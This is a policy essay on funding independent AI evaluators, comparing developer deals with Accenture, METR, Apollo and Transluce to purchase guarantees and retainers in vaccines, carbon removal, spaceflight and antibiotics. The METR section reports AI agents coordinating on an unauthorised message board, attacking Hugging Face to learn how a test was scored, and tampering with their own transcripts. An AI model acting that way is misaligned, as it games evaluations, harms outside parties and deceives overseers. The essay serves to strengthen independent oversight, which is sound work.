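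If Anthropic spent the whole $1 billion on Accenture's fees, Accenture would receive an average of $200 million a year. At a generous $1 million a year for each evaluator, that would pay for 200 people, more than four times METR's full-time staff. If three-quarters of the money went on computing and Anthropic's own costs, the rest would pay for 50.

The price is unknown, whether per assessment, per person or per year. The companies expect to invest over five years, but the contract itself could be shorter. The public terms also don't specify what Anthropic would owe if it cancelled. This is perhaps the most serious gap, because if Anthropic could drop a five-year plan after one year and owe nothing, Accenture would have little reason to build anything that only Anthropic could use.

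On its public terms, the agreement is a spending forecast attached to a service contract. Anthropic could turn it into a demand commitment by promising, for example, to buy 50 staff-years of evaluation annually for five years, at a price linked to researchers' pay. It would also guarantee a minimum level of access and owe a year's fees if it withdrew early.

Accenture may not need such a promise. It is a huge consultancy and could move most of the evaluators to other developers or to ordinary AI consulting if Anthropic lost interest. The two companies also do a lot of other business together, including a previously announced programme to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture can therefore afford to invest based only on an expectation of demand. A nonprofit with 40 employees and no other line of work couldn't safely do the same, so the agreement is a poor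 template for most of the field.

### What developers have agreed since

Anthropic said in September that many details of embedded evaluation were undecided, and this was still true of its deal with Accenture a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) lists Accenture among the evaluators the company is working with. But CNA reported the same day that all of Anthropic's partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture apparently did not yet have the employee-like access that the September announcement described.

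SecureBio has a much smaller arrangement. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. This leaves the decision to Anthropic, so SecureBio would be unwise to hire for a larger job yet.

METR's agreement with Anthropic contains a firmer commitment on access than any other a developer has announced. The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, and it allows METR to publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions.

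METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Developers and evaluators can evidently write fairly precise terms for access and publication when they want to. But METR charges no fee, so the agreement gives it no income.

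The contracts in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are more specific about the work and much shorter. Apollo Research will assess four claims in two stages, including the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, and will publish two reports. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

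Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make safety improvements. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. Developers may also be most willing to keep buying this kind of evaluation, because it helps them build better models.

METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). OpenAI has only "preliminarily agreed" to let METR assess its monitoring systems next, because the two sides have not settled the scope.

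Apollo's four months is the longest period announced for any of these four assessors. According to ITPro, OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and promised further embedded engagements in the longer term, but gave no quantity or price.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows the practical difficulty. Transluce can appeal disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives it some protection during the six-week pilot, which should end around mid-January 2027. Both sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but Transluce says the details have not been finalised. Until they are, it must either keep the team free for work that OpenAI may postpone or cancel, or assign those people to something else.

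## Guaranteed purchases in other sectors

Suppliers of vaccines, contraceptives, carbon removal and space transport have faced decisions like Transluce's with far more money at stake, and in each field buyers committed to purchases in advance. The buyers got most of what they wanted in three of the four cases, and it is too early to judge carbon removal. Other factors favored the same outcome each time, so it is hard to tell how much the commitments achieved.

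### The pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on the market since 2000, but it was too expensive for those countries and targeted the strains common in rich ones. Companies already had more suitable vaccines in late-stage trials, so the main question was whether anyone would build enough manufacturing capacity to supply poor countries.

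Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to solve this problem. In 2009 they launched the first advance market commitment through Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts with a price ceiling of $3.50 a dose. The designers expected a need for 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to supply a given share of them reserved the same share of the $1.5 billion. The fund paid this as a top-up on the company's early doses.

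Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019 lists the terms of each contract. In March 2010 the British company GSK promised 30 million doses a year. This was 15% of the expected need, so GSK reserved $225 million.

| Payment to GSK per dose | Early dose | Later dose, until 2016 | Later dose, from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Gavi and the recipient country | $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.05 |
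| From the donors' fund | $3.50 | nothing | nothing |
| Total | $7.00 | $3.50 | $3.05 |

At $3.50 a dose, the $225 million covers about 64 million of the 300 million doses in the contract. If the later price had stayed at $3.50, GSK would have received $450 million for those 64 million doses and $825 million for the other 236 million, an average of $4.25 a dose. Outsiders had little information about production costs, so it is unclear how much of that was profit.

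The contract guaranteed much less than these totals. The buyers had to order only 20% of a year's supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. That came to 13.5 million doses, less than 5% of the contract. GSK carried the risk that countries would want fewer doses than expected. In 2013 Gavi took over some of this risk from the other supplier, Pfizer, by guaranteeing payment for 80% of the doses in Pfizer's contracts for 2013 to 2015. In return, Pfizer cut its later price to $3.40 and then to $3.30.

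Coverage in the 73 eligible countries rose from 1% of children in 2010 to 48% in 2018, and 60 of those countries had introduced the vaccine by the end of 2019. GSK and Pfizer were the only suppliers for almost the whole decade. In June 2020, the Serum Institute of India won a contract with a vaccine priced at $2. Two days later, the donors withdrew the remaining money and moved it to a new fund for COVID-19, according to *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020).

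*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), reports early shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF says that Pfizer and GSK built only enough capacity to fill their contracts, and that the forecasts behind those contracts were too low.

An independent evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), found instead that the forecasts were consistently too high. Manufacturers had to pay to store unsold stock and stopped trusting the forecasts. Both accounts may be right about different years, since demand grew unexpectedly fast in 2011 but India later expanded its programme more slowly than planned.

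MSF's main criticism is that most of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, which got $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund, for vaccines they were already developing. The official evaluations largely support this. Gavi's summary of the 2015 evaluation says that two suitable vaccines were already at an advanced stage when the donors chose the disease. The 2021 evaluation found no evidence that the scheme sped up the development of new vaccines. It also found that GSK and Pfizer had invested about $500 million in capacity, but had planned at least part of this before the launch.

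Kremer, Levin and Snyder, economists who helped design the scheme, defend the price in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). They argue that critics should compare it with the lowest offer the companies would have accepted, which may be well above the cost of production. The designers didn't know what that offer was, and a vaccine saves so many lives that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much. The economists calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal, though they say this percentage depends heavily on their assumptions. They also concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less than it got.

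This is a good defence of paying generously, but it doesn't show that the fund was necessary. To test that, Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But countries may have wanted it more, and Gavi may have promoted it harder. The economists accept that nobody reliably knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their widely quoted figure of 700,000 lives saved covers all doses of the vaccine, including those countries would have obtained anyway.

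The commitment probably sped up supply, since GSK and Pfizer expanded each time Gavi offered new contracts. It is unlikely to have led to any inventions other than the cheaper multi-dose vials that both companies developed for poor countries.

### Contraceptive implants

A contraceptive implant is one or two small rods that a health worker places under the skin of the arm to prevent pregnancy for several years. In 2012 Bayer's Jadelle and Merck's Implanon each cost about $18 in poor countries. Few women there used implants, and demand was too erratic for either company to plan for much higher output.

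The Gates Foundation, several governments and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that negotiates medicine prices, started working on volume guarantees for contraceptive implants in 2012. Bayer's agreement covered six years and more than 27 million women, according to the Gates Foundation's *Innovative Partnership Reduces Cost Of Bayer's Long-Acting Reversible Contraceptive Implant* (2013). Merck signed a similar agreement on 2 May 2013. The Clinton Health Access Initiative reported that the price of an implant fell from $18 to $8.50.

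As a simplified example, suppose a foundation guarantees sales of ten million implants at $8.50 each. If health ministries and aid agencies buy only eight million, the foundation owes the manufacturer up to $17 million for the other two million. If they buy all ten million, the foundation pays nothing. In contrast, Gavi's donors paid a top-up on early doses even when demand was strong.

Manufacturers can afford such a large price cut because many of their costs don't depend on output. If a production line costs $50 million a year to run and each implant adds $3, four million implants cost $15.50 each and ten million cost $8 each. Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Expanding global access to contraceptive implants* (2015) gives this as the reason the guarantee should lower prices. The charity had already used a version of this method to reduce HIV drug prices, and Stanford Social Innovation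 Review's *Guaranteed Impact* credits those reductions with saving more than $600 million between 2008 and 2011.

Merck's agreement ran until 2018, and the company later extended the lower price to 2023 and then to 2025, according to Global Health Progress' *IMPLANON Access Initiative*. The last extension accompanied a new agreement with the Gates Foundation to increase production, so it isn't clear that Merck would have held the price without further help.

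Competition may also have brought the price down. Sino-implant (II), made by a Chinese company, cost a third as much as the other implants in 2007, and Kenya registered it in 2009. The Gates Foundation had funded this effort too, through the nonprofit FHI 360. FHI 360 (2023) shows that Bayer and Merck were already cutting prices in 2011 and 2012, before the guarantees. Jadelle cost about $24 in 2009. Its price fell by a quarter over the next three years, then by more than half almost at once. That sudden drop suggests the guarantee had a large effect of its own, though the threat from a cheaper rival probably made Bayer and Merck more willing to sign. The guarantees may also have hurt that rival by removing most of its price advantage.

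A lower price alone would not have put implants into use. The partners also had to improve supply chains and train health workers to insert implants.

### Frontier and carbon removal

Carbon removal companies take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it, for example by burying organic waste deep underground. Few customers have to buy this service, so a start-up has trouble persuading investors to pay for its first plant. Frontier, a group of corporate buyers led by the payments company Stripe, promised in 2022 to buy about $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. A second round, announced in Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), raised the total to $1.8 billion. The buyers in that round include Google and Anthropic, so at least two AI developers already belong to a demand commitment in another field.

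A company can't build a plant based on that total. The money has to become contracts between specific buyers and suppliers, as Hannah Bebbington of Frontier wrote in *Publishing Frontier’s offtake agreement template* (2024). Frontier uses two kinds of contract. In a prepurchase, the buyers pay a young company up front, usually between $250,000 and $1.5 million. In an offtake agreement, they promise to pay an agreed price per ton if and when the company delivers. Most offtake agreements are worth $10 million to $50 million, and together they accounted for $254 million of the $264 million that Frontier's buyers contracted in 2025.

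The gap between promises and deliveries is still very large. Frontier's *Progress* (2026) gives these totals for October 2026:

| Stage | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | $1.8 billion | |
| Contracted | $679 million for about 1.84 million tons | 38% of the money promised |
| Delivered | about 92,000 tons | 5% of the tons contracted |

The average contract price is about $370 a ton. Vaulted Deep, which buries organic waste, agreed to remove 152,480 tons between 2024 and 2027 for $58.3 million, or about $382 a ton.

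Many of the plants don't exist yet, so the low delivery rate doesn't show that the scheme has failed. For instance, Arbor signed a $41 million agreement for a plant that it expects to open in 2028, according to Latitude Media's *Frontier just backed a startup pitching CDR plus energy to data centers*. Deliveries are also speeding up, with about 64,000 of the 92,000 tons arriving since November 2025. But Frontier warns that some deliveries will probably be late and others may never happen.

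Some suppliers fail. Running Tide, an ocean carbon removal company, shut down in June 2024, and its chief executive blamed weak demand for carbon credits. Stripe had bought from it in 2021, the year before Frontier began. If a supplier closes after a prepurchase, the buyers usually lose their money. Under an offtake agreement, they lose only the carbon removal they expected, and the supplier's investors bear the financial loss.

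Frontier says that a dozen or so companies were working on carbon removal in 2022 and that there are now hundreds. It also counts more than 350 new corporate buyers and cites new laws that create demand in several countries. Frontier's own influence is hard to measure because start-ups may have been responding to the laws or to other buyers. Microsoft, which isn't a member of Frontier, has bought far more carbon removal than Frontier has.

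In its second round, Frontier plans to sign contracts of eight to ten years with about 10 to 15 companies. It will favour places where government policy is likely to pay for carbon removal once those contracts expire. Corporate commitments can keep suppliers in business for a decade, but the plans show that Frontier's main worry is who will buy from them after that.

### NASA's cargo contracts

NASA's 2008 cargo contracts are the closest precedent for AI evaluation, because NASA was buying a service from suppliers that had never provided it. It was about to retire the space shuttle and needed another way to send food, equipment and experiments to the International Space Station.

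NASA first helped companies develop their vehicles. From 2006, it paid them as they reached agreed milestones, such as raising private money or passing a design review. SpaceX eventually received $396 million and Orbital Sciences $288 million. Rocketplane Kistler couldn't raise enough private money, and NASA ended their agreement in 2007 after paying the company about $32 million.

On 23 December 2008 NASA ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion (about $133 million each) and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion (about $238 million each). Each company had to deliver at least 20 tonnes to the International Space Station by the end of 2016 at a fixed price, so the company would bear any cost overruns. Neither had yet flown its cargo ship or the rocket that would launch it.

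Both companies were late but succeeded. SpaceX made its first delivery under the contract in October 2012 and Orbital in January 2014. NASA later ordered more flights, and 29 of the 31 it bought under these contracts reached the station. The other two were lost when Orbital's rocket exploded just after launch in October 2014 and SpaceX's broke up in flight in June 2015. For several months in 2015 neither company could fly, so even with two suppliers under contract, NASA had to rely on Russian and Japanese ships to supply the station.

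NASA estimated in 2011 that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the agency's traditional way would have cost about $4 billion. SpaceX said it spent about $300 million on the rocket. NASA's figure comes from a cost model, so the true saving could be much smaller.

The effect of the cargo order is also hard to separate from that of the development money. The order probably mattered most to SpaceX, which was close to bankruptcy in late 2008, as its founder, Elon Musk, has often said. Orbital was an established company and would most likely have survived without it. But the development money alone would have left each company with a new vehicle and no certain customer.

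### What carries over to AI evaluation

A volume guarantee could make evaluations cheaper, but probably not by half. For the invented evaluator described earlier, the average cost of an engagement is $2.5 million in a year with eight engagements and about $1.8 million in a year with twelve, so a guarantee of twelve could justify a price cut of roughly a quarter. Beyond twelve, the evaluator would have to hire more people, so its costs would rise with its output, whereas Bayer could make millions more implants without expanding its workforce in proportion.

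The timing of payment matters more for a small evaluator than for a drug company. Payment on delivery works for Frontier's suppliers partly because they can show the contract to investors who will pay for a plant. A nonprofit evaluator can't sell shares, and a bank may not want to lend against a team whose members could resign. Instalments like NASA's suit it better. A developer could pay part of the fee when the team is in place, part when testing starts and the rest when the report is finished. If the evaluator failed partway through, as Rocketplane Kistler did, the developer would lose only the instalments it had already paid.

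The vaccine scheme also shows the harm a poor forecast can do. Demand for AI evaluation is even harder to forecast, because a developer can change its release schedule in a week, whereas UNICEF can at least estimate how many children will be born. If a developer commits to too few staff-weeks, the evaluator won't have enough people when several models appear at once. If it commits to too many, the developer pays for underused staff and will probably promise less next time. An annual review of the quantity would help, provided the developer couldn't use it to reduce the commitment to nothing. Similarly, Gavi's contracts let the parties move doses between years while the ten-year total stayed the same.

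A commitment made now would mostly benefit the few evaluators that developers already use, just as most of Gavi's money went to GSK and Pfizer. UNICEF left part of the expected demand out of its early contracts to attract new manufacturers. The Serum Institute eventually entered, but it had also received a lot of direct research funding. Buyers of evaluations could reserve perhaps a fifth of their spending for newcomers, but they would get less work from experienced teams in the meantime. Slow entry matters more for AI evaluation than it did for vaccines, because a newcomer that takes ten years to qualify would probably be too late to evaluate the most dangerous models.

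### Specifying quality in advance

Gavi could describe in advance the vaccine it wanted, and a published profile set out minimum requirements, including the strains a vaccine should cover. The WHO checked each product, and an independent committee then decided whether it qualified for the subsidy. The committee approved Pfizer's vaccine one day after the WHO did. Researchers could check the results afterwards by counting sick children. In Kilifi, Kenya, severe disease from the strains in GSK's vaccine fell by 92% among children under five.

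Carbon removal is harder to check. A company that spreads crushed rock on farmland to absorb carbon dioxide has to estimate how much the rock takes up. In 2022 there were no outside registries or agreed methods for permanent carbon removal, but registries have since verified deliveries from all the main approaches, according to Frontier. So buyers can commit before a measuring system is finished, although in this case everyone at least agreed that the aim was to measure tons of carbon dioxide.

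Evaluation has no equivalent unit. A contract can require 40 staff-weeks, a list of tests and a report by a certain date. An evaluator could meet these terms and still give the job to junior staff, run familiar tests and stop once the results looked reassuring. Thorough evaluators follow up odd results, which a contract can't list because nobody knows beforehand what they will be. For example, METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted the model's cheating, which a contract signed a year earlier would probably not have covered.

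A fixed price makes the problem worse. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes 40 staff-weeks, a superficial one takes 20, and a week costs $15,000. The evaluator saves $300,000 on each superficial evaluation. The buyer could pay a second team to repeat some evaluations and refuse to pay for any it finds superficial. If the fee is $2.5 million and the second team always catches superficial work, the buyer has to recheck at least 12% of evaluations to remove the profit from doing it. But the second team would miss some, so the buyer would have to check more often or impose a larger penalty, such as ending the whole contract.

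Paying by the week removes the reward for finishing early but gives the evaluator a reason to work slowly. A contract could also name the senior researchers who must take part and require the evaluator to publish its methods and list what it didn't have time to test. These terms would make careless work easier to spot, though they can't guarantee good judgement.

All of these safeguards assume that the buyer wants a thorough evaluation. NASA wanted its cargo to arrive, and a health ministry gains nothing from a vaccine that doesn't work. A developer's interests are more mixed, because a lenient evaluator could spare it a delayed release and bad headlines. If the developer also decides whether the work is good enough and who gets the next contract, evaluators may become more lenient without being asked.

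Kremer and colleagues see poor countries' contributions to the price of a new vaccine as a market test of its quality. A developer's willingness to pay for an AI evaluation is much weaker evidence of quality, because the developer might be paying for a thorough investigation or for a reassuring report.

Gavi had people who neither made nor bought the vaccines decide which ones qualified. In 2019, its nine-member committee included public health specialists from Ghana and Tanzania and two executives of small biotech companies. A similar committee for AI evaluation could approve the plan for each engagement and judge the finished work, but it would be difficult to find experts with no ties to a developer.

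Such a committee would also attract lobbying. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may press for a specification that fits their own product and excludes their rivals', and an evaluator with a well-known set of tests would have the same incentive. The committee could avoid this by leaving the choice of tests open and judging each evaluation afterwards. But the evaluator would risk doing months of work that the committee rejects, so it would probably want a higher price or part of its fee in advance.

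## Paying evaluators to be available

An availability payment is a fixed fee for being ready to supply something, regardless of how much the buyer uses. Towns fund fire brigades this way. If they paid per fire, a quiet year could bankrupt the brigade, and a town could not sensibly prevent that by guaranteeing a minimum number of fires.

Purchase guarantees work for vaccines and cargo flights because the buyer wants as many as it has ordered. An availability payment is better when the buyer rarely needs the supplier but needs it immediately when it does, as after an AI incident. It is also better when the buyer wants to use as little of the product as possible, as with a new antibiotic.

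### Antibiotic subscriptions in the UK

The more doctors use an antibiotic, the faster bacteria become resistant to it. Doctors therefore save new antibiotics for infections that older drugs can't cure, which leaves their makers with few sales. The American company Achaogen won US approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018. It sold less than $1 million of the drug that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. The US government had paid for a good part of the drug's development, but Achaogen still had to pay for manufacturing, sales staff and further studies after approval.

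A volume guarantee could have kept Achaogen in business, but a hospital that has already paid for 10,000 courses of an antibiotic has a reason to use them. A subscription avoids this because the payment doesn't depend on how much of the drug is used. Suppose 1,000 patients a year need a drug that costs £2,000 a course. The company would earn £2 million from sales. With a £10 million subscription, it would earn £10 million whether doctors treated 300 patients or 3,000.

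In 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England started paying for two antibiotics by subscription, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam. Each company received about £10 million a year for three years, with an option to extend the contract to ten. NICE, the body that judges whether treatments are worth their price, estimated how much each drug would improve patients' health. It also considered the value of having a working drug in reserve in case resistance spread.

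The NHS then opened the scheme to more drugs and to all four UK nations. It invited the first bids in August 2024, with funding of £100 million a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. An expert panel convened by NICE now scores each drug against published criteria, and the score determines the fee. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* gives the annual fees for England used to calculate the totals below.

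| Share of maximum score | Annual fee | First three years | Maximum of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million | £60 million | £300 million |
| 70–79% | £15 million | £45 million | £225 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million | £30 million | £150 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million | £15 million | £75 million |

A company should be cautious about relying on the last column, because the first contract lasts only three years. The NHS can then extend it by up to three years at a time. It can also move a drug to a lower band, or end the contract if the drug is no longer worth a subscription. Developing an antibiotic usually costs far more than £60 million, so the UK's fees can make a new drug profitable only if other countries pay too.

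To receive the fee, the company also has to guarantee supply, and it can't tie its sales representatives' pay to sales of the antibiotic. Part of the fee depends on performance.

It is too early to know whether subscriptions lead companies to develop new antibiotics. Both drugs in the pilot were already on the market, and the wider scheme accepts only drugs that have regulatory approval or are expected to get it soon. The NHS has shown that a health service can put a price on readiness and pay it regardless of use. However, it had good evidence from clinical trials that the drugs worked, and buyers of readiness often have much less evidence than that.

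### Emergent's reserved factory

In 2012 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up three sites that were supposed to produce vaccines quickly in a pandemic. One was a factory in Baltimore owned by Emergent BioSolutions. HHS spent about $137 million renovating and preparing Emergent's facilities but then gave the three sites very little work.

*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reports that officials estimated the cost of keeping one site ready at $30 million to $60 million a year. But before the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS spent an average of about $4 million a year on orders. In 2018 an internal review found that two of the sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. Officials avoided formally declaring the sites ready for some services, because HHS would then have owed the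 sites fees it had no money to pay.

HHS found the money after the pandemic began, awarding Emergent a contract in May 2020 that grew to about $651 million, including $542 million for reserving capacity. Emergent charged $27 million a month for the reservation, even if it produced nothing. When it did produce vaccine for the government, the fee counted towards the cost. Emergent's chief financial officer told investors in July 2020 that the reservation cost the company very little, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021).

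HHS already had evidence that the factory wasn't ready. In April 2020 its own reviewers found failures in the factory's quality systems, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found that employees lacked training for their jobs. In June, an adviser to the government's vaccine programme warned that Emergent's staffing plans looked inadequate. The contract required Emergent to keep the capacity "in a state of readiness", but HHS still paid the monthly fee.

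Emergent was making vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at the factory. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found that a batch of its vaccine contained material from AstraZeneca's. HHS then withheld $18.5 million of the monthly fee, and production stopped from April to July. HHS and Emergent agreed to end the contract in November.

*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reports that poor quality control wasted nearly 400 million doses. The total later rose to 525 million. The FDA still cleared about 180 million doses from the factory for release. The Select Subcommittee says Emergent received $330 million under the contract, but GAO lists $506 million in payments for reserved capacity in 2020 and 2021, so the true cost is uncertain.

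The Select Subcommittee's Democratic staff and GAO both concluded that the sites weren't ready. GAO's agreement matters because it is nonpartisan, while readers might suspect partisanship in the staff's report on a contract that the Trump administration had awarded. The two disagree more about the cause. Congressional staff focused on managers and officials who ignored warnings, and asked whether stricter contract controls could have prevented the losses. GAO focused on the years without regular work. Emergent had made small batches for clinical trials before the pandemic, but officials said this experience didn't necessarily carry over to full-scale production.

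Both explanations are plausible, and they suggest different remedies. Officials told GAO that a site's capability was hard to judge unless the site was making a product, so regular orders would have tested the factory and kept its staff in practice. But HHS also paid after failed inspections, and more tests would have achieved little if payment didn't depend on the results.

Announced inspections are also easy to prepare for. An outside consultant wrote that Emergent employees removed warning tags from two containers of vaccine material about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the factory in February 2021, and put the tags back that evening.

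### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good example of the service an availability payment could buy from an AI evaluator. METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms on 29 July, 16 days after the period under investigation ended. The three investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August. METR published its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

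The investigators had seven questions to answer, including what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI added the question of whether the test contributed to the behaviour, and it chose the dates the investigation covered. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and how the behaviour arose in training.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

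METR significantly revised and expanded its report after the return visits, so a two-day investigation would have been considerably worse. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. It also raised the investigators' rate limit for its models from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

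METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits were probably worth more than the work would have cost in wages. At a salary of $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day, three people working full time from the first visit to publication would have cost about $120,000. Anyone paying for a similar investigation would need to budget for a lot of computing.

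It is harder to secure evaluators who can start the same evening. METR had them in July, but only by taking them off other work. If two developers had called in the same week, it might not have had people available.

### A retainer for incidents and sudden releases

A retainer pays a particular team to be available. In AI evaluation, it could require six named researchers to start work within 48 hours of an incident, or within a few days of learning that a developer plans to release a model early. The team would need working accounts, signed confidentiality agreements and tested software beforehand.

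Suppose such a team costs $4.2 million a year, and each call-out costs another $0.5 million, mostly for computing. If there are two call-outs a year on average, an evaluator paid only by the call-out has to charge $2.6 million each time to break even. But if call-outs happen at random and independently, there is a chance of *e*⁻², or about 14%, that a year has none, so the evaluator would lose the full $4.2 million roughly one year in seven. With a retainer of $4.2 million and a charge of $0.5 million per call-out, it breaks even every year, and the buyer pays the same on average.

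The retainer also makes it cheaper to ask for help. A developer unsure whether an incident is serious might hesitate to spend $2.6 million on an investigation. It would hesitate less over $0.5 million, and less still if someone else paid for the computing.

The NHS wants doctors to hold new antibiotics back, whereas the public wants AI incidents investigated promptly. But a developer could pay for an excellent team and never call it, while telling everyone that independent investigators were available. The contract should therefore list the events that trigger an investigation, such as an agent gaining access to an outside company's systems. It should also let someone other than the developer decide whether such an event has occurred.

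The developer would also need to agree on access in advance. METR has said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR read transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. If the two sides had settled some of this beforehand, METR could probably have started sooner and asked for the larger set of transcripts on the first day.

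### Testing whether the team is ready

The buyer should test the team before paying the first full instalment, and then a few times a year without warning. A meeting to review procedures would reveal little. Emergent had experience with small batches but failed at large ones, so a drill for an AI evaluator should use as much data as a real incident would, perhaps a thousand transcripts with millions of tokens each.

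The organisers of a drill could use transcripts from an old incident and add events for the team to find. This would show what share of the events the team misses, which METR couldn't measure at OpenAI. Some agents there had tampered with their own transcripts, so that a command appeared to return a result it hadn't. METR's automated search found this in 96 transcripts, but METR knew the search had missed several cases and couldn't tell how many more there were. If the organisers planted 100 such cases and the team found 60, the buyer would have a rough idea of how much to trust the team's next report. The organisers would have to change the planted events each time, or the team would learn to look for them.

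A drill should also test the developer. It could measure how long the developer takes to retrieve the transcripts, open accounts for the investigators and raise their usage limits. Delays in these steps could ruin a short investigation even if the investigators performed perfectly.

Payment should depend on drill results. For example, the buyer could pay 70% of the retainer in regular instalments and the rest after successful drills, and suspend all payments if the evaluator failed twice. The buyer shouldn't hold back too much, because the evaluator has to pay its staff every month and could fail a drill through bad luck.

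Neither the evaluator nor the buyer should judge the drills. The evaluator wants to be paid. The buyer's interests are less obvious, but they can also bias its judgment. HHS avoided declaring its factories ready when it couldn't afford the fees, and later paid Emergent for readiness that inspectors had found lacking. A small outside panel with technical staff would be more reliable, although it would cost more.

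### Work between incidents

Two four-week investigations and four one-week drills a year would leave the team about 40 weeks for other work. Staff who spent that time waiting would lose skills and probably leave. Scheduled evaluations would keep them in practice, since evaluations require similar tools and judgement to investigations.

The difficulty is that other clients would then be relying on the same evaluators. Vaccine companies hesitated to use the HHS sites partly because they feared the government would force them out in an emergency. A developer that had booked an evaluation before a major release would similarly worry if its evaluators could leave to respond to an incident at a competitor.

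A large evaluator could solve this with a rota. If it had 24 suitable researchers, six could be on call for three months at a time while the other 18 did scheduled evaluations. Those on call would do work they could drop, such as improving software, building new tests or studying old incidents. Everyone would still spend most of the year on scheduled evaluations. A nonprofit with a dozen researchers would find this much harder, because six people on call would be half its staff.

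Large organisations therefore have an advantage. HHS officials hoped to attract bigger manufacturers to the programme that was to replace the vaccine sites, because these could keep their workforce prepared through commercial work and would need less government money. Accenture could presumably keep staff prepared this way more easily than METR. But experienced investigators are scarce, and a big consultancy would still have to prove in drills that it had them.

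The contract should also stop the evaluator from selling the same hours twice. If on-call staff earned $2 million from other customers, the evaluator could deduct half of that from the retainer. Deducting all of it would leave the evaluator with no financial reason to find useful work for those staff.

The contract should also limit how many developers one team covers. Suppose each developer calls out its team twice a year on average, at random times, and each investigation lasts four weeks. A team that covers one developer has about a 14% chance of receiving another call-out during an investigation, while a team that covers five has about a 54% chance. The real risk could be higher, because developers may release similar models at around the same time and run into similar problems.

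### Who should hold the retainer

The developer is the simplest choice to pay the retainer, because it controls the data and can give the team access immediately. It also has the most to lose from an embarrassing report. METR received no fee, but it wrote in its report that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. A team that received $4.2 million a year from the developer would have one more reason to be tactful. METR's rules also wouldn't allow it to accept a developer's retainer.

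A foundation could pay without these conflicts but can't make a developer cooperate, whereas a government could require cooperation by law. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US, and suggested requiring investigations above a certain level of severity. The main risk is that a government loses interest between emergencies. HHS officials sought money to keep the vaccine sites ready, but the department's budgets for 2018 to 2020 didn't include it. A multi-year appropriation would help, as would a fund that collected money from several developers.

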